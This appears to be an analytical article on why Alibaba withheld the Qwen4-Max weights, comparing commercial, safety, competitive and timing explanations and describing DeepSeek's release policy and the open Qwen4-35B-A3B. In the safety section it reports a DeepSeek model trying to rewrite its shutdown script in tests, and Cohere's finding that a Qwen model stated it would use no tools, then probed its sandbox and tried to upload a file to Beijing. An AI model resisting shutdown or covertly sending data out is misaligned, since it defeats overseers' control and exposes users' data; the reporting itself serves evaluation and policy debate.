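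The cloud results show no sign that opening the flagship hurt sales. Anyone could download Qwen3.8-Max for the last seven weeks of the September quarter, and cloud revenue from outside customers grew 64% in that quarter, up from 45% the quarter before. This is weak evidence, because cloud revenue depends on much more than one model and demand for computing was rising everywhere. Still, if hosts took many customers from Alibaba, the effect was too small to slow overall cloud growth.

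The size of Qwen4-Max also gives Alibaba some protection against other companies that might host it. A model that large needs more memory than most single servers have, and serving it cheaply requires many machines and many simultaneous users. According to leaked notes from a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that third parties could not match DeepSeek's costs for serving its own models and that few companies were willing and able to try. Liang had an interest in reassuring the investors, but models this large are hard to serve cheaply.

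However, the companies that can host a model as large as Qwen4-Max are mostly big cloud providers, which have the most money to compete with Alibaba and already have many customers. The model's size keeps out small hosts, which would have taken little business from Alibaba anyway.

Two other Chinese developers have shown that a company can publish its weights and still charge for its API. On 13 August DeepSeek published new weights for V4-Pro under a permissive licence and announced that its peak price would rise from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens. The new price is about $4, not far below what Alibaba charges for Qwen4-Max. 虎嗅网 notes that the increase gives other companies hosting the model more room to undercut DeepSeek, so the company is taking a risk. Z.ai, which had also been publishing its flagship weights, raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and usage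 still grew by 400%.

DeepSeek and Z.ai show that a developer can release its weights and still have power to set prices, at least while demand is growing this fast. Neither case proves that Alibaba would earn as much with open weights as with closed ones, since both companies might have earned even more from closed models.

### What licences have earned

Alibaba could have published the Qwen4-Max weights and required large hosts to buy a licence, as it did with Qwen3.8-Max. If free-riding hosts were its only worry, it could have kept that arrangement and demanded more from them. So the commercial explanation depends partly on how much money a licence can bring in.

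Moonshot's experience is the best available evidence. In July the IT company Chinasoft International disclosed an agreement to share token revenue with Moonshot but did not give the percentage. Paddy Srinivasan, who runs the American cloud company DigitalOcean, confirmed to Reuters that it had a commercial agreement with Moonshot. DigitalOcean's payments cover not just permission to use the models but also help with running them efficiently and early access to new ones. In late August Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over Kimi K3, and wanted up to 30% of what they earned from offering it. The talks were at an early stage and none of the companies had confirmed the terms.

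These deals could become valuable because the three American companies have huge numbers of customers. But as of late August, no developer's published accounts showed licence fees as a significant source of income, according to 虎嗅网.

Independent hosts in China are too small to pay much. SiliconFlow, the largest of them according to its stock-market prospectus, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. That is well below the revenue threshold in the Qwen3.8-Max licence, so it would owe nothing. Even if it paid 30% of its revenue, Alibaba would receive $2.3 million, as much as its AI-related products bring in every two hours. Revenue from those products is running at over $10 billion a year. For licence fees to equal 1% of that, hosts would have to sell about $330 million of access to Qwen models a year and pass on 30%.

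SiliconFlow's revenue also weakens the case for closing the weights. If the leading independent host in China earned so little from all its models, such companies cannot have taken many sales from Alibaba in 2025. The market has probably grown since, because Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both came out in the summer of 2026, and American hosts may be much larger. But in China, only big clouds such as those of ByteDance and Baidu could take many sales from Alibaba or pay it much in licence fees. Both companies develop their own models and have little reason to pay Alibaba to promote Qwen.

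A better commercial reason to close the weights may be that companies would otherwise run the model themselves, as the Qwen3.8-Max licence lets them do with that model for free. Wu listed large state-owned companies, carmakers, manufacturers and biotechnology firms among the customers with strong demand for Alibaba's AI services. Many of them can afford the hardware, and some would prefer to keep their data on their own machines. With Qwen4-Max, they have to buy access from Alibaba or use a different model.

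Alibaba could in principle charge for internal use too, but it would struggle to collect because a carmaker can run Qwen on a private network without telling anyone, whereas a host advertises the models it sells. Keeping the weights closed avoids this problem.

Companies can still earn money from models with open weights. Z.ai earned 534 million yuan in 2025, about 74% of its revenue, from installing models on customers' own systems. Customers evidently pay for help with a model whose weights they could get for free. But Alibaba's AI-related products earn the same amount in about three days.

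### What the accounts leave out

Nobody outside Alibaba can check these arguments against the sales of its flagship models, because the company doesn't report Qwen-Max separately from other products. Its four reporting segments are e-commerce, AI cloud and computing services, AI labs and applications, and everything else. Even "AI-related products" covers more than access to Qwen, so the category's rapid growth could come largely from customers who rent computing power to train or run their own models.

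The September-quarter results also contain no sales from the general release of Qwen4-Max, which came more than six weeks after the quarter ended, although 饶 dates the release to September. The December-quarter results will include sales from its first six weeks, combined with the cloud unit's other sales.

To test the commercial explanation properly, an outsider would need to know how many customers left Alibaba's API for a third-party host or their own servers after the Qwen3.8-Max weights came out, and how much Alibaba collected in licence fees. If many customers left and few paid for licences, closing the weights of the next flagship was an obvious response. Alibaba has those figures, but they do not appear in its published segment results.

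## The explanation from safety and Chinese policy

Alibaba may instead have kept the weights closed because it thought publishing them was too dangerous. A model that writes software well and can work unattended for two days could also help someone break into computer systems, and Alibaba could not control copies people had downloaded.

### Why publishing weights is riskier than selling access

A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and answers, watch for customers who try to misuse the model, and close their accounts. It can't do this for copies that people download and run themselves. Suppose Alibaba learned that a certain kind of request gets Qwen4-Max to help with attacks. It could start blocking such requests the same day. If it had published the weights, it could only release a corrected version and hope that people switched, and anyone who wanted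 to misuse the model would keep the old one.

A recent test of a DeepSeek model gives some idea of how much these safeguards matter. The Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI found that the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation, which covered the August version of V4-Pro and came out on 25 November, as 程 reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). By then the weights had been online for over three months, so the 40% figure is the relevant one for people running their own copies. However, the test measured whether the model resists control, and safeguards may be more or less effective against criminals who ask for help.

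Alibaba also can't withdraw the Qwen4-Max weights once it publishes them, but it can hold them back now and publish them next spring if no serious problems appear. A cautious company might therefore wait even if it thought serious harm was unlikely. This is probably the best argument for the safety explanation, because it doesn't require Alibaba to believe that Qwen4-Max is exceptionally dangerous.

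### What Alibaba did to make Qwen4-Max safer

Alibaba says it removed training data meant to improve the model's attack skills but kept data for defensive tasks, such as finding and fixing software flaws. Stan reports that it also added training to make the model less likely to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Jornal Económico's *Alibaba lança novo modelo de inteligência artificial com reforço da cibersegurança* (2026) describes a company statement that the filtering was deliberate. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) adds that Alibaba combined coding tests with security checks during training, apparently so that the model's own code would have fewer vulnerabilities. These checks protect customers from the model's mistakes and have little to do with misuse.

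ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA que prioriza la ciberdefensa* (2026), a story from the news agency EFE, mentions in one sentence that the model is closed and that Alibaba filtered its training data. The two measures serve different purposes, since filtering makes the weights safer to publish. It keeps certain knowledge out of the model, so a downloaded copy would lack that knowledge too. A company that plans to open a model therefore has more reason to filter the data than one that can rely on safeguards on its servers.

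| Protection | Does a downloaded copy have it? | Can the user remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack data left out of training | yes | partly, with further training |
| Training to refuse dangerous requests | yes | yes, usually more easily |
| Filters on requests and answers | no | – |
| Monitoring customers and closing accounts | no | – |
| Corrections after release | only if the user installs a new version | – |

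Supporters of the safety explanation can reply that further training weakens the protections in the first two rows. Refusals are usually easier to undo than filtering, because the model still contains the knowledge and has only been trained not to reveal it. Reversing the filtering would require collecting the missing material and training the model on it. Few groups could afford to do that with a model of 2.4 trillion parameters, but any one of them could publish its altered version for everyone else to use.

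Another reply is that the filtering left the model able to find flaws in programs, which defenders want to fix and attackers want to exploit. Alibaba may therefore want to see who uses this ability and for what, which it can do only on its own servers. This is a better reason to withhold the weights than the risk of further training, because it applies to the model as Alibaba built it.

Neither reply explains why Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August. That model is the same size, and people who downloaded it got none of Alibaba's server-side safeguards. Qwen4-Max scores only about a tenth higher on Alibaba's own test of professional work. If safety explains the change, Alibaba must have either decided that the new model crossed some safety threshold or become more cautious in general. Either is possible, but the reports on the launch mention no test of how much Qwen4-Max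 would help an attacker. And if the filtering was new in Qwen4-Max, then Qwen3.8-Max, the flagship that anyone can download, has less protection than Qwen4-Max.

Alibaba's silence also counts somewhat against the safety explanation. The company used the launch to advertise its safety work, and could easily have added that it was withholding the weights for safety reasons. That would have sounded more responsible than wanting to earn more money. But it would also have prompted questions about Qwen3.8-Max, and a company advertising a model as safe is unlikely to want to call it too dangerous to publish.

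### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it decides whether a model is safe to release. The summary shows that a leading Chinese developer of open models takes the case for withholding some weights seriously. It is not evidence that Alibaba followed similar rules, because it covers only DeepSeek's models and came out 17 days after Qwen4-Max.

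DeepSeek will decide separately whether to approve a model's hosted service and the release of its weights, so it may offer a model through its API without releasing the weights. Its reasons are the missing safeguards and the loss of control described above, as 刘 explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026).

The policy covers four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological risks
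- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale
- loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves and models that people can no longer correct or shut down

In each area, DeepSeek first tests what the model can do and then whether it tends to do it. A model that could deceive people but rarely does poses a different risk from one that deceives them readily. Finally, DeepSeek considers whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. They may be enough for the hosted service but not for releasing the same model's weights.

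DeepSeek then assigns the model a level in each area by comparing it with open-weight models and with the leading models that companies offer only through services they control.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | the model passes the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | at least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | DeepSeek analyses how close the model comes to its red lines, applies safeguards (preferably ones that still work after a download), considers a release in stages, and gets its ethics committee's approval |
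| L3 | at least equal to the leading closed models | the red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin, and the ethics committee approves |

A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. To judge how close a model comes to one, the company will estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain those estimates are, and how much the model adds to existing risk. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not release the model.

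The levels do not depend on a model's overall rank, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that is mediocre at most tasks but excellent at finding software flaws could be L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for everything else.

DeepSeek will also test models without its server-side safeguards, as someone who downloads the weights would run them. 程 lists this test as a condition for L2, but 刘 and TechNode report that it applies to every model DeepSeek intends to open. The second account makes more sense, because DeepSeek could easily put a model at too low a level if it tested the model only with the safeguards on.

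The comparison with other open models is sensible because, if people can already download a model that is better at planning cyberattacks, a weaker one adds little danger. But DeepSeek's limit will rise whenever any company releases a more capable open model, and it will almost never fall, since nobody can recall published weights. One careless release by a competitor could move DeepSeek's next model from L2 to L1. DeepSeek partly addresses this by also estimating each model's contribution to the cumulative risk.

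DeepSeek's own staff will make most of these judgments. The ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that release them. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep their safety promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

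Outsiders will get some information from the model cards. In each new card, DeepSeek must confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy, name the areas of risk it covered, summarise the results, including those of outside evaluations, and give the reasons for the release.

DeepSeek's rules might not have prevented the release of a model like Qwen4-Max. Qwen4-Max trails the best closed models on most of Alibaba's benchmarks, and the filtering should have made it weaker at cyberattacks than its general coding ability suggests. Both facts suggest a level of L1 or L2 for cyberattacks, though general benchmarks are a poor guide to that ability, and the model's levels in the other three areas are harder to guess. At L2, DeepSeek could publish the weights after further tests and its committee's approval.

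### Cohere's test of an open Qwen model

Stan links Alibaba's safety work to an incident involving Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the smaller open model that previewed the Qwen4 architecture. On 26 October the Canadian AI company Cohere announced that the model had tried to send data to Beijing during a security test. Cohere sells AI systems that businesses can run privately, so it benefits if businesses distrust Qwen.

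Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads, a task from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do security analysts' work. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) summarises Cohere's account. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, but then it listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a short placeholder text to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere was running the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access.

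Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and the model wrote a normal detection rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. At that rate, a company making a million agent calls a day would see fewer than ten attempts. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, nevertheless warned that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", as Constantin reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (2026). Cohere gave its own post a more restrained title, *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*.

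Cohere said it could not tell whether the upload was deliberate or a habit left over from training. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) reports that outside researchers thought a habit was more likely. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated work environments and reward them for completing tasks. If those environments regularly stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to store files there by default. Ivan Zhang, another co-founder of Cohere, said the company's own models had also picked up strange habits in training.

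Some critics also objected to how Cohere investigated the incident. To find out what triggered the upload, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command, which may have steered it towards uploading. The experiment therefore can't show how often Qwen would try an upload unprompted, though the first attempt happened before the experiment.

Alibaba's view of the incident is unclear. Reuters contacted the company outside business hours and could not immediately reach it, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026).

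The incident gives Alibaba little reason to keep Qwen4-Max closed. Customers of a hosted model already send all their requests to Alibaba's servers. A company that worries about its data reaching Alibaba is safer running downloaded weights on an isolated machine, where an upload would fail as it did in Cohere's test. But the incident does show how hard it is to recall open weights, since Alibaba can train the behavior out of its next model but cannot correct the copies of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that people already have.

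Alibaba also can't have filtered Qwen4-Max's training data in response to Cohere's announcement, except perhaps for some late adjustments, because it opened the model's preview only 16 days later and training a model of this size takes much longer. But it could have decided at the last minute to keep the weights closed. It may have wanted to avoid another embarrassing discovery in an open model, although outsiders can test a hosted model too.

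### What Chinese officials have said about safety and openness

In July 2024, well before Alibaba released Qwen4-Max, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee resolved at its Third Plenum to set up a system for supervising AI safety. Such a system could eventually cover the publication of weights.

In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the party's leadership body, that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. He called for faster work on AI laws and for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. But Xi and the Central Committee set general goals, and neither statement stopped Alibaba from publishing the Qwen3.8-Max weights in August 2026.

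Official policy has also favoured open models. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan, AI Plus, to spread the use of AI through the economy. The plan supports open-source AI communities and the sharing of models, tools and datasets, and encourages universities to give students credit for open-source work. The government could support open models in general and still want companies to withhold the most dangerous ones. DeepSeek's policy similarly combines the two aims, and draws on red lines from a framework written by Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory.

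China's 2023 rules on generative AI are also an unlikely reason for the closed weights. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to that public. The rules applied to Alibaba once it launched Qwen4-Max as a service, whether or not it released the weights.

There is no public evidence that a Chinese regulator asked Alibaba to keep the weights closed. Neither Alibaba nor the reports on the launch mention such a request, though Chinese regulators can give companies instructions privately. A general ban on publishing the weights of the strongest models would be hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's policy, which leaves the decision to DeepSeek's own committee and allows even L3 models to be published under certain conditions. Regulators could have made a request to Alibaba alone, but it is unclear why they would single out a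 company that had published a model of the same size in August.

Alibaba could also have acted without being asked. If its managers expected future laws to restrict the publication of powerful models, they might have preferred to wait for the rules before releasing weights they could not take back. Alibaba would lose little by waiting, especially if it expected to earn more from a closed model.

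## Competition with other labs, and how to tell the explanations apart

Competition with other Chinese developers could explain why Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, which neither money nor safety explains very well. Competition may also explain why the company kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed in November. On this view, a company publishes the weights of its best model only when it needs attention.

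In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that most Chinese developers mainly want to build the best model they can, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and that they turned to open weights because they needed people to notice their models, use them and send feedback, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. A programmer there might never open an account with an unfamiliar company in China, but might well try its model on an American host. If Lambert is right, a company has less reason to open its models once programmers know it.

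### The summer of 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. Only one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI ranked above it on the Intelligence Index at the time. No model had attracted as much attention worldwide since DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, according to Nusca's *Is Alibaba’s Qwen3.8-Max China’s next top AI model?* (2026).

President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai the next day and called on countries to encourage open source. That weekend, 18 and 19 July, Alibaba announced that it would release a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters and open weights. Lambert considered this a big change for Alibaba.

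Moonshot published the K3 weights on 27 July, as Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models, confirms. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max a week later, on 3 August, and said the model beat K3 on important benchmarks. It released the weights on 12 August, according to Qwen's log. Two days later, another Chinese lab, Z.ai, released GLM-5.3, which scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, level with K3 and two points above Qwen3.8-Max.

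These events fit the competition explanation well. While Alibaba kept its Max models closed, Moonshot and Z.ai alternated in having the best open-weight model, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* recounts. Then K3 became the most discussed model in the world, and within three days Alibaba promised open weights. It can't have trained a model of that size in response, but it could have decided to open one that was nearly finished.

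Xi's speech came between the two announcements, which makes the timing harder to interpret. Alibaba may have wanted to show support for the president's policy, or it may have decided weeks earlier and saved the news for the conference. The speech was also less one-sided than that line about open source suggests. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi next spoke about keeping AI secure and controllable, and argues that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two goals.

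### Whether Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max because it was ahead

The simplest version of the competition explanation fails for November because Alibaba was not ahead. Qwen4-Max trailed on most of Alibaba's own benchmarks, and it was far behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on one coding test.

Alibaba was also behind Moonshot in August, despite what it said at the launch. Featherless compared eight benchmarks for which both companies had published results. K3 did better on seven, and Qwen3.8-Max was ahead on the other by at most 0.2 points. The companies did not always test under the same conditions, but K3's overall lead is fairly clear. Alibaba trailed Moonshot both when it opened its flagship and when it closed the next one, so a change from trailing to leading cannot explain the change in policy.

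The Intelligence Index also can't show whether Alibaba caught up with its rivals between August and November, because Artificial Analysis changed the index in between and the two months' scores are not comparable.

Moonshot's behaviour is another problem for the simple version. In July it had the strongest Chinese model and more demand than it could serve, yet it published the weights. It had already promised to do so, and breaking the promise would have been embarrassing. The shortage of computing capacity that Krywko describes was another reason to publish, though it applies less to Alibaba.

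The best evidence for the simple version comes from September. According to TechNode, Alibaba's 2 September update of Qwen3.8-Max took first place on a leaderboard for front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. Alibaba had released its flagship's weights three weeks earlier, and it sold this better version as a service. But this could equally have been a return to its usual practice.

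A subtler version of the explanation is that Alibaba no longer needed the attention, even though it was behind. News outlets in India, Portugal, Paraguay and Saudi Arabia covered the launch of Qwen4-Max, so a closed flagship still gets publicity. Programmers mostly know Qwen from its small models. In *Open models recap*, a July podcast, Lambert said Qwen's biggest models had never stood out as much as its small ones. He expected the open Qwen3.8 flagship to make headlines but not to hold people's interest for as long as Kimi K3. If Alibaba concluded the same after August, it would have seen little benefit in opening another flagship.

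This version is plausible but hard to test because it could explain either decision. If Alibaba had opened Qwen4-Max, someone could have said it was behind and needed attention, and now that the model is closed, they can say it already had enough. Testing the theory requires a separate measure of how much a company needs attention, such as its share of the requests programmers send through OpenRouter. Alibaba was not among the companies Zhang named from OpenRouter's top ten in early August, which suggests that it did need attention then. A similar ranking from just before the November launch would help show whether its position had improved.

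### Whether Alibaba was protecting its new architecture

Companies can also withhold weights to keep a design from their rivals. Running a model requires code that describes its architecture, so publishing usable weights reveals the design. Alibaba changed three parts of the network for Qwen4-Max and described them only in outline in the launch post. According to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, the Qwen team gave no detailed formulas and did not cite similar published work, including some by DeepSeek. The team's graph of the training run shows progress as a percentage, so readers can't tell how much text the model learned from.

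However, Alibaba had already published a model with the new architecture, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in August. It released the model early so that developers could prepare for the Qwen4 family, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026). (News reports from that week put the release on 26 August, which makes the date of 24 August doubtful.) Rivals therefore had almost twelve weeks to study the design before Qwen4-Max came out. Alibaba also knew the design was valuable, since it said the new architecture significantly reduced the cost of training and running models, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026).

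The first small Qwen4 model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, further weakens the secrecy argument. Alibaba opened it on 4 December with the same main features, including the lookup table for short sequences of tokens, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Qwen's page for the model explains how to load it with Transformers, a widely used open-source library, so a competitor can read how the parts fit together.

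Alibaba still has secrets. Qwen4-Max is about 19 times the size of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and a design that works in a small model can become unstable in a large one. Alibaba reports that the main training run had no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error that can waste days of computing. Its rivals would surely like to know how it avoided them, but they would not learn that from the weights, which are the result of training and contain no record of the process. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max while keeping its training data and methods private, and could have done the same with Qwen4-Max.

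The full-size weights themselves are a better reason for secrecy. The underlying network of Qwen4-Max seems to compare better with its Chinese rivals than the finished model does. A company that is good at the later stages of training could perhaps turn Alibaba's weights into a better assistant than the one Alibaba sells. Lambert similarly predicted that other companies could train K3 further until it matched the best closed models in specialised fields.

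Few companies could do this. Lambert's guest Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, expected further training of K3 to be extremely hard, since just loading the weights takes an entire server of recent Nvidia chips. Those that could include Alibaba's main competitors, though they have large networks of their own and might not want to switch. Alibaba accepted the same risk with Qwen3.8-Max, so this argument works only if Alibaba considers the Qwen4 network much more valuable than the Qwen3.8 one.

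### Whether the weights are only late

Alibaba has not said that the weights of Qwen4-Max will stay closed, and it may still intend to publish them. The summer releases give some idea of how long publication normally takes.

| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | none before launch | 18 or 19 July | 11 November |
| Launch | 16 July | 3 August | 16 November |
| Did the developer promise the weights? | yes, for 27 July | yes, at the preview and again at launch | no |
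| Weights | 27 July | 12 August | unpublished on 4 December |
| Days from launch to weights | 11 | 9 | more than 18 |

Little can be concluded from the timing alone, because whether Alibaba was late depends on whether we count from the launch or the preview. By 4 December, twice as much time had passed since the launch of Qwen4-Max as Alibaba took in August to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max after launching it. But only 23 days had passed since the preview of Qwen4-Max, and Alibaba had published the Qwen3.8-Max weights 24 or 25 days after first showing that model.

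The lack of a promise to release Max's weights is stronger evidence against a mere delay. Moonshot and Alibaba both announced in July that weights were coming, well before anyone could download them. A company that plans to publish has good reason to say so, because some developers will wait for its model instead of building on a competitor's. If Alibaba had already decided to open Max, it probably would have said so in November, when it promised only smaller models.

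Alibaba may not have decided whether to release the weights. It could be running more safety tests, working out a new licence, or waiting to see how well the API sells. Any of these would explain why it neither promised a release nor ruled one out.

Technical preparation is a less likely cause. Brand says that developers of open models now often give hosts the weights in advance and have the necessary changes to vLLM ready days or weeks before a release. Much of the software that Qwen4-Max would need exists, since Qwen4-35B-A3B already works with vLLM and several similar programs. Alibaba also released a small model first this time, whereas in the summer it published the flagship's weights two days before those of the 27-billion-parameter model.

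The delay explanation also has a time limit. Alibaba launched new flagships in May, August and November, so the next one could arrive around February 2027. If it does and the Qwen4-Max weights are still unpublished, Alibaba will have kept the model closed for as long as it was the company's best. Publishing the weights after that would be a different policy from the one it followed in August.

### How future releases could settle the question

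These explanations can all be true, partly because they answer different questions. Competition may explain why Alibaba made an exception in August, while wanting to earn money from its best model explains why it usually keeps the Max tier closed. Safety concerns could have made an already attractive decision easier. Alibaba must have had some reason for its usual practice, so "return to the usual practice" doesn't really compete with the other explanations. But it changes what needs explaining, because it makes the decision to open Qwen3.8-Max more surprising than the decision to close Qwen4-Max.

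If Alibaba published the Qwen4-Max weights next spring, that alone would not show why it had kept them closed. The release might simply have been delayed, Alibaba might have waited to see whether safety problems appeared, or it might have held the weights back for commercial reasons until it had a stronger model to sell. The licence and any reasons Alibaba gave would help to tell these explanations apart.

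Qwen4-Plus, the tier below Max, could be a better test of the explanations. If it turns out weaker than Qwen3.8-Max, which anyone can already download, publishing its weights would add little danger. Keeping them closed would then suggest commercial reasons, as would releasing them under a strict licence aimed at companies that host models.

If Webster is right that the government has not made up its mind, new rules are possible, and they would presumably apply to Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek as well. If all of these companies stopped publishing their best weights at about the same time, regulation or a shared worry about safety would become a much more likely explanation. If the others keep publishing and only Alibaba stays closed, the reason is probably Alibaba's own business.

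| Explanation | What it predicts | What has happened so far | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Alibaba sells its best model and gives away smaller ones that attract customers | Max is closed and the first small Qwen4 model is open, but cloud sales grew faster while the previous flagship was open | Alibaba also closes Qwen4-Plus, or opens Max only after replacing it | Alibaba opens its next flagship at launch under a permissive licence |
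| Safety | Alibaba withholds models above some level of danger | Alibaba filtered the training data but named no danger level, and had opened a model of the same size in August | Alibaba publishes release rules like DeepSeek's, or other Chinese developers also start withholding weights | Alibaba opens a more capable model without new safeguards |
| Competition | Alibaba opens its flagship when rivals' open models take attention from Qwen | It promised open weights three days after Kimi K3, but closed Qwen4-Max while still behind Moonshot | Another open model has K3's success and Alibaba responds by opening its flagship | Such a model appears and Alibaba's flagship stays closed |
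| Return to the usual practice | Max models stay closed and smaller ones open | Five of the six Max models are closed | The next Max model is closed too | Alibaba opens the next Max model |
| Delay | Alibaba publishes the Qwen4-Max weights before it launches a successor | No promise and no date, though by 4 December the wait since the preview was no longer than in the summer | Alibaba announces a date | A successor arrives and the weights are still unpublished |

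## The smaller Qwen4 models that are open

On 4 December 2026, eighteen days after launching Qwen4-Max, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, the first of the smaller models it had promised. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use the model, alter it and sell access to it. The model accepts text, images and video, up to 1,048,576 tokens at a time, and writes text. Qwen4-Max accepts the same kinds of input and about the same amount.

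The version of Qwen3.8-Max that people could download in August had no vision and always reasoned before answering. Qwen4-35B-A3B has vision. Its users can also choose one of three levels of reasoning or switch reasoning off, according to a guide to the model from Unsloth, which makes software for running models locally. The long context is native, whereas Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the August preview of the Qwen4 architecture, handles 262,144 tokens unless the user extends it. Alibaba's hosted version still has some extras, including built-in tools, according to the passages of the model card quoted in らぼまる's *Qwen4-35B-A3B、Hugging Faceに公開 MoEで高速推論* (2026).

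Apache 2.0 is much looser than Flash-Next's custom licence, and the difference may matter in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, argued that under the EU's AI Act the preview's licence was more important than its architecture. The Act spares developers some paperwork if they release a model under a free and open-source licence, and Apache 2.0 fits that description better than a licence that restricts commercial use.

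### Whether other sizes are coming

Qwen4-35B-A3B is the only open Qwen4 model so far. Alibaba also published it in FP8, a format that stores most weights in eight bits. As of 4 December, Qwen's recent activity on Hugging Face showed no other size.

Many developers wanted a Qwen4 model with 27 billion parameters. According to a Chinese report, 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), they called Qwen3.8-27B the king of its class and were asking for a Qwen4 successor before Qwen4-Max came out. The roadmap EconoTimes described also included one. Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, reports that the Qwen team says more open models are coming, but gives no sizes or dates.

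Alibaba may well open a 27B Qwen4 model too, since it opened both the 27B and 35B sizes in the Qwen3.6 generation. The two sizes suit different users. Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token and needs about nine times as much computing per token as Qwen4-35B-A3B. But it needs less memory than a mixture of experts of similar ability usually does. A dense 27B Qwen4 model would be slower than the 35B model and quite possibly better.

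Faisal also contrasts Alibaba with DeepSeek, which had announced a day earlier that it might withhold the weights of its most powerful models. The contrast is weak, because Alibaba is withholding its most powerful model too. DeepSeek's rules would probably allow it to publish a model like Qwen4-35B-A3B after a standard safety assessment, since much stronger open-weight models already exist.

### How large the model is

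Reports give different sizes for the model because they count different parts of it. The main network has 35 billion parameters, a lookup table for short sequences of tokens has another 20.5 billion, and a module that drafts several tokens ahead has about 2 billion. The model's Hugging Face page lists a total of 57 billion for all three parts. *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B* (Kellogg, 2026) gives about 55 billion because it leaves out the drafting module.

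Reports also disagree about the number of active parameters. The model card gives 3 billion, while Hugging Face's launch post gives 3.8 billion, which Faisal repeats. The two figures may include different parts of the model. Either way, the model uses about a twentieth as many parameters per token as Qwen4-Max.

| | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | 35 billion | 125 billion | 2.4 trillion |
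| Active per token | about 3 billion | 6 billion | 71 billion |
| Lookup table | 20.5 billion | 51 billion | 328 billion |
| Table's share of the two together | 37% | 29% | 12% |
| Weights | open, Apache 2.0 | open, custom licence | closed |

The smaller the model, the larger the share of its parameters in the table. That makes sense for a model meant for personal computers, because the table can sit in cheaper, slower storage than the other parameters.

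### How the Qwen4 architecture works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In most models, every layer has an attention step, which draws on earlier tokens, and a second step that processes the result. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are in the second step. Qwen4-35B-A3B has 256 experts in each such layer and sends each token through eight of them, plus one that every token uses.

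An ordinary attention layer stores a record of every earlier token and reads all of these records each time it processes a new one. Doubling the length of a text therefore doubles the memory the records take up, and each new token takes longer to process. On a home computer, the records of a long document can leave too little memory for the model itself.

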